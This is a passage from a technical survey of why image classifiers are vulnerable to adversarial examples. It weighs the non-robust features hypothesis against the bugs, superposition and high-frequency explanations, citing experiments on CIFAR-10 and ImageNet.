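The new attack fools $f$ almost every time, but it hardly ever transfers, and a network trained on its perturbations learns the visible shapes instead. The attack's second term rewards extra evidence for the original class, which could itself steer the new network towards the wrong label. Random targets remove this problem, because the original class then gives no useful clue to the assigned label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that, with random targets, accuracy on unaltered pictures was 11.3%, about chance, compared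 with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. Under the fixed rule it was 7.8%, compared with 33.4%.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features. Every picture is either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so its later vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

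Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results, which don't contradict their claim that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that nothing can be learned from the perturbations that don't transfer, as their account of transfer predicts. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of learnability against transfer, it fell on the existing trend line.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. He points out that for any robust feature, there is a non-robust function that matches it on all natural data and differs only on altered inputs. Every dataset therefore has "non-robust features" under the definition, and the argument that interesting ones exist depends on the experiments.

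### Leakage and distillation

Those experiments might have worked for other reasons, such as robust features leaking into the perturbations. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this leakage using ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could verify exactly. He trained a linear model on only these features of the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so leakage may account for a larger share than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a deep network could pick up leaked features that a linear model misses.

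Under the fixed rule, the same test gave 6.81%, below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of that result. Engstrom and colleagues called the concern valid but replied that their main thesis still holds, given the fixed-rule result.

A different objection is that the new network copies the old one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes, so that it still made many mistakes, and kept the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, with its wrong answers as labels. These pictures had no adversarial perturbations. A new network trained on them alone reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In a second experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels then classified 91% of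 real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiments are a kind of distillation, and that the perturbations are not needed for learning.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network can inherit an ability to classify new photographs only if the old one used features that generalise, so this kind of distillation is the same as their own hypothesis. They also cited Nakkiran's dataset, whose labels agree with the old network's answers just as well, but from which the new network learns nothing useful. Both replies are sound, but they show only that the perturbations contain something predictive, not how they encode it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) instead gives a geometric explanation, in which the two networks have very similar decision boundaries.

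### When can a network learn from perturbations alone?

A linear classifier with two classes shows the basic mechanism. Suppose its weights are the sum of the training pictures, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, so that $w=\sum_k y_kx_k$. The best l2 perturbation towards a target label $t$ is then $\epsilon\,t\,w/\|w\|$. If a second classifier learns by the same rule from $N$ perturbed pictures with random target labels $t_n$, its weights are

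$$w'=\sum_{n=1}^{N} t_n\Big(x_n+\epsilon\,t_n\frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big)=\sum_{n=1}^{N} t_nx_n+N\epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The pictures mostly cancel out because their labels are random, so their sum grows only as $\sqrt N$, while the perturbations all add up in the direction $w$ and their sum grows as $N$. With enough pictures, the second classifier therefore comes to agree with the first.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the training pictures are nearly orthogonal, meaning they hardly correlate with one another, and that the perturbations are much smaller than those used in practice. Under these assumptions, each perturbation is a weighted sum of the training pictures, and a network trained on perturbed pictures with random labels gives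 the same answers as the original network, except on some inputs that strongly resemble a few training pictures.

They also added perturbations to pure noise, so the new network was trained without any natural images. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on each of the three datasets they tested. The network reached 26% to 33% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), but only about 10% on CIFAR-10.

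In a second paper, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the assumption about the data and allowed any budget. For the simplest loss, the perturbation of picture $n$ points in the direction

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k+\xi_n,$$

where $T$ is the training time, $\Phi$ is a positive weight that depends on the two pictures, and $\xi_n$ is a small remainder. The proof approximates each network by a simpler function. The two networks agree on a test input if it lies far enough from the decision boundary of both approximations and if the approximations themselves agree. This last condition assumes a good part of the conclusion. The theorem also needs very wide networks, with a width that grows with the square of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture that square is about 9.4 million, although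 about 100 units were enough in the team's tests on Gaussian data.

These theorems show that the second network copies the first, whether or not the first has learned anything general. One test in the earlier paper used random noise as images and assigned the labels at random, so the data contained no class features. A network trained on perturbations still recovered those labels almost perfectly, given enough dimensions and samples. A perturbation can therefore store accidental patterns in a training set as well as real ones, which is consistent with both Wallace's reading and the features hypothesis. The earlier theorem for natural images also covers only random targets. Covering labels that are always flipped required assuming that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features, which is the point in dispute.

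*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can sort perturbations by label even when they are made for a two-layer network at, or close to, its random starting weights. Such a network has learned almost nothing, so success at sorting perturbations is weak evidence of features in the data. The relevant test is accuracy on unaltered photographs. Results from simple models also call for caution. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy on Gaussian data even when an attacker has made almost all the training labels wrong, but this doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10.

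### Features that depend on the training method

The experiments so far all use supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests whether non-robust features help under other kinds of training. It compares supervised learning with three self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to represent two altered copies of a picture similarly. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion modelling, it learns to remove noise.

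The team built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 from supervised networks by matching the networks' internal representations, then trained an encoder on each version with each of the four methods. They froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on its output, and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy from the original images, so a score of 1 would mean that no accuracy was lost. They took the lowest score across the four methods as a feature set's true usefulness. The lowest score was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one. In the original supervised experiments, the corresponding scores were close, at 0.854 and 0.823.

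The comparison isn't quite even. The construction placed no limit on changes to the robust pictures, but kept changes to the non-robust pictures within an l2 norm of 0.5. A non-robust picture therefore still shows an ordinary object, usually one that doesn't match its label, and an encoder trained without labels is likely to represent that object rather than the faint pattern added to it.

An experiment in the appendix partly answers this objection. It starts from random noise, so no object competes with the pattern, and it takes the non-robust features from self-supervised models. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would get 10%.

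| Source of the features | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked-image learner | Diffusion learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image model | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each kind of model learned most from features of its own kind, though for masked image modelling the advantage over contrastive learning was negligible. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. The separation between methods is not complete, however. A standard attack on the contrastive objective left a classifier with 70.3% accuracy, and simplifying the objective to pushing an image's representation away from its original position lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

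The team concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and compares them to backdoors, meaningless marks that an attacker plants in training data to trigger a chosen label. The comparison goes too far, because a planted mark predicts nothing about natural photographs, while networks trained on relabelled pictures do classify natural photographs. A feature is useful by the original definition if it correlates with the label, and no result from self-supervised learning can change that correlation. The results do undermine the idea that any capable model will find the same non-robust features in the data. Engstrom and colleagues had already declined to claim this, but the account of transfer should be qualified to say that networks share these features mainly when they learn from similar objectives.

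Some adversarial examples transfer more widely than this would suggest. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that perturbations made for a neural network also reduce the accuracy of classifiers that use hand-designed features, such as counts of edge directions. The study used only CIFAR-10 and one source network, without repeated trials.

### Fragile parts of recognisable things

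If non-robust features are real, many of them may be small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of a dog. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They call such features entangled, and contrast them with dataset artefacts that have no connection to the visible object.

To test this, they trained a network on pictures relabelled by a fixed rule, so that robust features pointed to the wrong class. They then tested it on pictures rebuilt from a robust network's representations, in which only robust features were supposed to be informative. If the non-robust features had nothing to do with the robust ones, the network should have scored below chance. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, depending on how robust the source network was, slightly above the 10% expected from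 guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, where guessing gives 11.1%.

This supports entanglement, although the CIFAR-10 effect is small. The argument also assumes that the rebuilt pictures contain no ordinary non-robust features, and later evidence suggests that such pictures do contain them. The robust network may have added fragile patterns while redrawing the pictures, and the entanglement would then be a property of that network rather than of the photographs.

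Springer and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better when the source network is slightly robust. The improvement was large for attacks aimed at a specific wrong class, and the best results came from source networks trained against perturbations with an l2 norm of up to about 1/16. This is hard to explain with the simplest account of transfer, which implies that a network with standard training should be the better source because it relies more on non-robust features. They infer that networks share their more robust features more widely, while each standard network learns its own selection from many equally predictive fragments.

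### How many attacks exploit features?

Nakkiran had to look for bugs on purpose. To estimate how often ordinary attacks find them, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measures whether other networks notice the perturbation. For each attacked network, the team trained four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random seeds, and averaged their output probabilities into one prediction $\tilde f$. The score for an adversarial example $x_{adv}$ made from a picture $x_{src}$ is

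$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}.$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for unaltered pictures of the two classes. Suppose the outputs for horses and ships are 0.8 apart on average, and an attack on a horse moves the ensemble's output by 0.04. The score is then 0.05, and the attack is probably a bug in one network. A score of 1 means the attack changed the ensemble's output as much as replacing the horse with a ship would on average.

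A test with random image changes suggests that the score captures a real difference. The team flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured adversarial pictures, as had been done to the network's training pictures. A network learns to ignore such changes, so a feature it learned from the data should survive them. After the changes, the network still gave the target label 95.1% of the time for ordinary attacks at 16/255, but only 3.9% of the time for attacks built with Nakkiran's method. For Nakkiran's attacks, it returned to the true label 85.7% of the time.

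The table gives the team's CIFAR-10 results for three training methods. "Bugs" is the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10, and a dash marks a budget with no reported share. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that small changes to its weights do not raise the loss much.

| Budget | Standard: accuracy | Standard: bugs | SAM: accuracy | SAM: bugs | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: bugs |
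|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most adversarial examples from the weakest attacks on a standard network are bugs, but almost none are at the usual budget of 8/255. The exact shares depend on the cut-off. At 1/255, lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the share of bugs from 64.3% to 23.1%. The team expects a continuum between bugs and features, and warns that the method may fail where repeated training runs give very different networks. The score can also mislabel individual cases, since it would count a quirk shared by all five networks as a feature and a predictive pattern learned by only one of them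 as a bug.

The SAM columns are the best evidence for two separate weaknesses. SAM removes many bugs at small perturbation budgets, but the perturbation needed to alter the features has an average l2 norm of 0.38, the same as for a standard network. For the adversarially trained network, the average is 1.61.

The score also helps explain a weakness in the original robust dataset, whose pictures were supposed to contain only robust features. In the team's replication, standard training on that dataset gave 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. (The original tests used l2 budgets of 0.5 or less, while an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an l2 norm of up to 1.74.) *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* had reported a similar shortfall, 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and took it as a sign that vulnerability comes from the model as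 well as the data. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10, so most of them exploited features rather than bugs. The new network had apparently rebuilt fragile features from pictures meant to exclude them. When the team used it to generate another "robust" dataset, the results looked much more like non-robust pictures than robust ones.

### How much of the hypothesis survives

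The existence of useful non-robust features is well established, because several independent teams have made the fixed-rule experiment work. The original experiment reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and later ones have ranged from 16.8% to 51.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. Kumano and colleagues obtained both the lowest figure, by perturbing only a few pixels, and the highest, with an l-infinity budget. The results of Mouton and colleagues on medical images also support the existence of these features, though they did not use the fixed rule. It is less certain that networks rely on these features more than on visible shapes. In Nakkiran's l-infinity version with ordinary PGD, the new network's predictions matched the shapes more often than the perturbations.

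The share of attacks that use non-robust features depends on the budget, the training and the attacker's goal. At 8/255, ordinary PGD against a standard network exploits them almost every time, yet Nakkiran's attack, at the same budget, found a bug for 98.6% of pictures. The fact that PGD usually exploits features therefore doesn't show that bugs are rare. The hypothesis does not explain all adversarial examples, and the paper that proposed it did not claim that it does.

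## Could crowded internal representations be the cause instead?

Non-robust features and bugs differ in whether a pattern predicts the label in natural pictures. Another explanation is that adversarial examples arise from how a network stores what it has learned. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has to score 1,000 classes from a layer with 512 dimensions, so the classes must share dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This sharing causes interference, meaning that a change in one feature also changes the values the network computes for others. An attacker could therefore alter the computed value of a feature without changing the evidence for that feature in the image.

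In this work, a "feature" is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in very small networks and suggested that it is linked to adversarial examples.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three features. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so an even arrangement places the three 120 degrees apart:

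$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad w_3=\big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

If the features have strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the layer holds the sum $h=x_1w_1+x_2w_2+x_3w_3$. To read feature $j$ back, the next layer projects $h$ onto $w_j$:

$$w_j\cdot h \;=\; x_j+\sum_{i\ne j}x_i\,(w_j\cdot w_i).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Each pair of directions has an overlap $w_j\cdot w_i$ of $\cos 120°=-0.5$, so fully activating one feature lowers the readout of each of the other two by 0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can remove such errors.

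| Strengths of the three features | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 |

The first row is recovered perfectly. In the second, two features are active together and both lose half their strength, so the arrangement works well only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. The third row is an attack in which small amounts of features 2 and 3 weaken feature 1 but leave no trace of themselves in the output. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as requiring both that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still read each feature back to a stated accuracy.

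The effect grows with the number of features. If 1,000 features share 286 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is at least about 0.05. An attacker who changes each of the other 999 by 0.01, choosing the signs to match the overlaps, shifts the readout of the remaining feature by about 0.5. This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, applied to features instead of pixels. But the size of the effect depends on the norm. If the attacker has a fixed l2 budget over the features, evenly spread superposition multiplies the possible shift only by the square root of the number of features per dimension, which is 1.9 here.

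### Toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of sparse features into a few hidden units and then rebuild it. Without superposition, in which features share dimensions, the output for the first feature weights the inputs by $(1,0,0,0,\dots)$, but with it the weights are more like $(1,\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,\dots)$ for some small $\epsilon$. More training data would not remove the small entries, because sharing dimensions is the best solution for a small layer. The team attacked these networks with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's l2 norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

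Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and argued that superposition may be the primary cause. The first of their four lines of evidence is theoretical. Superposition could explain, among other things, why attacks transfer (similar data lead to similar arrangements of features) and why adversarial training lowers accuracy (a network without superposition has room for fewer features). The features hypothesis also explains both facts, so they don't favour either account.

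The second line is an experiment on toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$. Superposition can be measured as the number of features per dimension, which is the sum of all the squared weights in $W$ divided by the number of hidden units. This works because the direction of each learned feature has a length of about 1. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data of different sparsity, from every feature always being active to each being active 10% of the time. Sparser data produced more superposition and greater vulnerability, apart from one dip where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

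For the third line, they trained the same kind of model on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard model as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had already seen adversarial training reduce superposition, though they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input's norm to eliminate it.

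Both toy experiments are interventions, but each supports a narrower causal claim than the general one that superposition makes models vulnerable. In the first, Gorton and Lewis controlled the sparsity of the data, which also changes the inputs under attack. They argue that this change should make the sparser models look more robust, so the true effect would be larger than measured. The second shows that adversarial training reduces superposition, but not that this reduction makes the model robust. The robust models also resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

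### The evidence from ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis's fourth line of evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the full list of features in a real image network. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. They reasoned that an autoencoder with a fixed number of active entries should do worse when a layer packs more features together. They compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with l2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, allowing the autoencoder 8, 16 or 32 active entries. Reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks.

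The difference in training is again an intervention, but the link from reconstruction error to superposition is an assumption. Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no other change that would lower the error. But a robust network may ignore much of the fine detail in a picture, which could make its activations simpler and easier to reconstruct even if its features overlap no less. Even if reconstruction error does measure superposition, the experiment shows only that making a network robust reduces superposition, not that reducing superposition makes a network robust, as the hypothesis requires. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to test this.

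They also counted active dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A one-step attack raised it only to 128. This evidence is correlational, since unusual activations of any kind might use more dictionary entries. *Line of Sight* (2025), which examined PGD attacks on a model that answers questions about images, also provides correlational evidence. The attacks usually changed hundreds of autoencoder features, and the features that changed most had no apparent connection to the new answer.

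### Does adversarial training discard the fragile features?

The two accounts may describe the same process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network lose its non-robust features, which predict well but fail under small perturbations. Fewer features then share the space, so superposition falls.

Elimadi tested this with the same toy model of 100 features and 20 units. On ordinary synthetic data, adversarially trained models represented fewer features than standard models did at all four sparsity levels tested, which Elimadi chose from the range where this difference consistently appears. To find out which features were missing, Elimadi built a dataset in which the values of 30 randomly chosen "robust" features were multiplied by 6.0 and those of the other 70, "non-robust" features were multiplied by 0.2. At every sparsity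 level, the adversarially trained model dropped all 70 non-robust features and no others. The standard model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

The match is perfect, but the design makes it likely. The attack budget was 10% of the average input norm, or about 0.9 or more on these data, while a non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could therefore change such a feature by several times its maximum value, and ignoring the feature adds little to the model's error. The task also has no labels, so these features are fragile only because their values are small. An attack cannot reverse their correlation with a class, as it can with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and leaves tests on real networks to future work.

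If Elimadi is right, the ResNet18 result is weaker evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. Adversarial training would make a network robust by removing fragile features, and the extra room in its layers could be a side effect of removing them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, gave an earlier and different account of what adversarial training removes. They argue that it mostly keeps the features from standard training and cleans up a small part of each one. They analysed a two-layer ReLU network on data made from sparse combinations of hidden features whose directions are all at right angles. They proved that standard training gives nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs and almost none under small attacks, even with unlimited data. This happens because gradient descent leaves a faint mixture of all the features in each unit. A natural input contains only a few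 features and hardly activates the mixture, but an attack can activate it by adding a little of every feature. Adversarial training removes these mixtures.

This is much the same weakness as the $(1,\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,\dots)$ pattern, but here it arises from how the network learns rather than from a shortage of space. In experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, most units' weights changed little in direction during adversarial training, as the theory predicts. But that training started from the standard network's weights, which favours a small change.

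### Widening the bottleneck

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested interference in classifiers. In their toy task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so it can be recalculated after an attack. The network passes information about $k$ classes through a layer of $m$ dimensions. An attack succeeds if it changes the prediction but not the correct answer. When $m$ equalled $k$, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. The table shows accuracy under attack as crowding increases.

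| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Moving right along a row adds classes, which by itself makes the task harder. However, the network kept 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions, so the number of classes can't explain the whole effect.

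The team also derived the best l2 perturbation for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$. It is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$, where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions used to read out the two classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match gives only limited support to the crowding explanation, because the formula holds for any linear network of this form, whether or not its representations are crowded.

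The transfer results are more informative. When the input features were independent, different training runs arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between runs. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every run, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues tested real images by putting a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer and training it on CIFAR-10. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the classes other than its source and target. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Crowding in this layer therefore shapes what an attack does. But at an attack budget of 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and only 13.8% with ten, although accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%.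 The team cites these figures to show that vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity. The figures also show that relieving the crowding in the last layer barely improves accuracy under attack. Features may still be crowded in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Robust networks with more features

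If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, calculated the share $p_i$ of the total activation that went to each dictionary entry, and defined the number of effective features as

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

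Four entries with equal shares count as 4 effective features, while four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition.

Adversarial training raised $F$ when the task was easy or the network was wide, and lowered it when the task was hard or the network was narrow. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it cut the number of effective features in the early layers by up to half but increased the number in the deep layers up to fourfold. In a network a quarter as wide, the increase disappeared. These findings may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, since telling apart ImageNet's 1,000 classes is much harder than classifying CIFAR-10 images.

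Bereska and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy, best used for comparisons. It depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and $F$ also rises when a network spreads its activity more evenly over the same features. Even so, the result is evidence against a simple rule that more features per unit make a network more vulnerable.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

The accounts disagree about whether a model with no superposition would be vulnerable. It should be safe if superposition is the only cause, but vulnerable if fragile evidence in the data is enough. The earlier example with features A and B shows that fragile evidence can be enough in principle, because the two features had two dimensions to themselves and a small shift still made the classifier fail. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, crowding alone made the network vulnerable. The evidence itself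 wasn't fragile, since the network resisted every attack when it had enough room.

The two explanations also differ on the experiments with wrongly labelled pictures. Suppose an attack raises a network's score for "ship" by adding faint traces of fur and wheels, only because their directions overlap with that of "ship". A new network trained on these pictures would learn to associate fur and wheels with "ship" and do badly on real photographs. The fixed-rule network did far better than chance on such photographs, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the class. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks are interfering combinations of useful features. This could explain the result if overlapping features tend to belong to the same classes, and Stevinson and colleagues did find that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions. But the explanation would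 then depend on predictive patterns in the data, as the features hypothesis does.

Interference is a more plausible cause of adversarial bugs, which exploit quirks of one trained network. If two networks store the same features in different arrangements, a perturbation tuned to the overlaps in one should fail on the other, as it did in the toy models trained on independent features. None of these studies checked whether interference causes the bugs that Nakkiran produced.

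A direct test would be to reduce superposition in a real image network without changing its training data and then measure its robustness. Bereska and colleagues suggest trying this with softmax linear units, an activation function that could constrain superposition.

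## Do image classifiers use high-frequency signals that people cannot see?

According to the frequency account, non-robust features are mostly fine detail too faint for people to notice. This can be true only if classifiers use such detail. Researchers have checked whether they do with three kinds of test, which can give opposite results for the same band of frequencies.

- An information test trains a network on one band alone and measures how well it classifies.
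- A reliance test takes a network trained on ordinary pictures and removes a band from the test pictures.
- A sensitivity test adds something in one band and counts how many answers change.

Suppose every ship image in a dataset contains a faint, fine-grained mark, but a network has learned to recognise ships by their hulls. The frequency band containing the mark carries information about the label, but the network doesn't rely on it, since removing the mark doesn't change the network's predictions. The network may still be sensitive to changes in that band, because strong fine-grained noise could disrupt how it detects hulls.

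### Splitting pictures by frequency

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, they show eight test pictures, each split into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part by a circular filter with a radius of 12. The network correctly classified all eight originals and their high-frequency parts, even though a person can barely make anything out in the high-frequency parts. It misclassified the low-frequency parts, which look almost the same as the originals.

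The team used such cases to argue that accuracy and robustness conflict. If removing a picture's high frequencies changes a network's answer, the removal is a successful attack whenever the allowed perturbation is larger than the distance between the picture and its low-frequency part. The argument is valid, but it applies to adversarial examples only where that distance is small.

The eight pictures are also hand-picked. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) filtered the whole CIFAR-10 test set at the same radii in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*. They then tested a ResNet-50 with standard training, which had an accuracy of 95.4% on unfiltered pictures. The table compares their results with those of an experiment in which Wang, Wu and colleagues trained networks on one part only and tested them on unfiltered pictures.

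| Radius | Share of frequencies inside | Trained on low part, tested on unfiltered pictures | Trained on high part, tested on unfiltered pictures | Standard network, tested on low part | Standard network, tested on high part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 61.7% | 20.0% | 15.9% | 82.3% |
| 8 | 19% | 71.5% | 9.2% | 32.1% | 41.0% |
| 12 | 43% | 75.2% | 10.0% | 81.5% | 15.9% |
| 16 | 78% | 77.1% | 12.8% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

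The two teams used different networks and training recipes (the ResNet-18 reached only 85.6% with ordinary training), so small differences across the table mean little. A network trained on the innermost 5% of frequencies classified 61.7% of unfiltered pictures correctly, while a standard network given only those frequencies classified 15.9% correctly. This difference is large enough to show that those frequencies contained useful information that the standard network could not use without the rest of the picture.

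At a radius of 12, the standard network correctly classified 15.9% of the high-frequency parts, a little above the 10% expected from guessing. Images like the eight examples are therefore uncommon. Removing these frequencies still lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 81.5%, so the network used them, but mostly together with lower frequencies.

### How much information the high frequencies hold

Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet models on severely high-pass filtered pictures and got more than 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 0.1%. So fine detail can help a classifier, even though the column for training on the high part makes it look nearly useless.

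The figures don't conflict, because Yin and colleagues applied the same filter in training and testing, while Wang, Wu and colleagues trained on filtered pictures and tested on unfiltered ones. The latter team's high-pass networks reached 94% to 99% on their training pictures, but low frequencies, which were missing from those pictures, make up most of the amplitude in the unfiltered ones. For networks trained on the low frequencies, the change was much smaller, since restoring the high frequencies adds little amplitude to a photograph. Wang, Wu and colleagues concluded that the link between low frequencies and labels generalises better. That may be true, but the mismatch between training and test pictures would produce much the same results even if both bands were equally informative.

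Lin and colleagues got a better estimate for CIFAR-10 by training a network on pictures that combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different class. They labelled each picture by its high frequencies, but to a person it looks like the photograph that supplied the low frequencies. The network classified 64.2% of the high-frequency parts correctly at a radius of 12, compared with 15.9% for the standard network. Above a radius of 16 it did no better than chance. Much of the fine detail in CIFAR-10 pictures is therefore informative, though a network with standard training uses little of that information when given only the detail.

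High frequencies can also identify where a picture came from. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports that a model trained on high-pass filtered, greyscale pictures identified which large image dataset each one came from with 79.2% accuracy. Models trained on low frequencies also did well.

Low frequencies carry at least as much information useful for classification as high frequencies do. Yin and colleagues got over 30% accuracy on ImageNet from images blurred into simple blobs of colour. With a milder filter that kept about 4% of the frequencies, accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 76.2% on unfiltered images.

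People miss high-frequency detail largely because it is faint. Yin and colleagues had to increase the contrast of their high-pass filtered images to make the detail visible. A network can amplify a faint signal as much as necessary.

### Reliance without necessity

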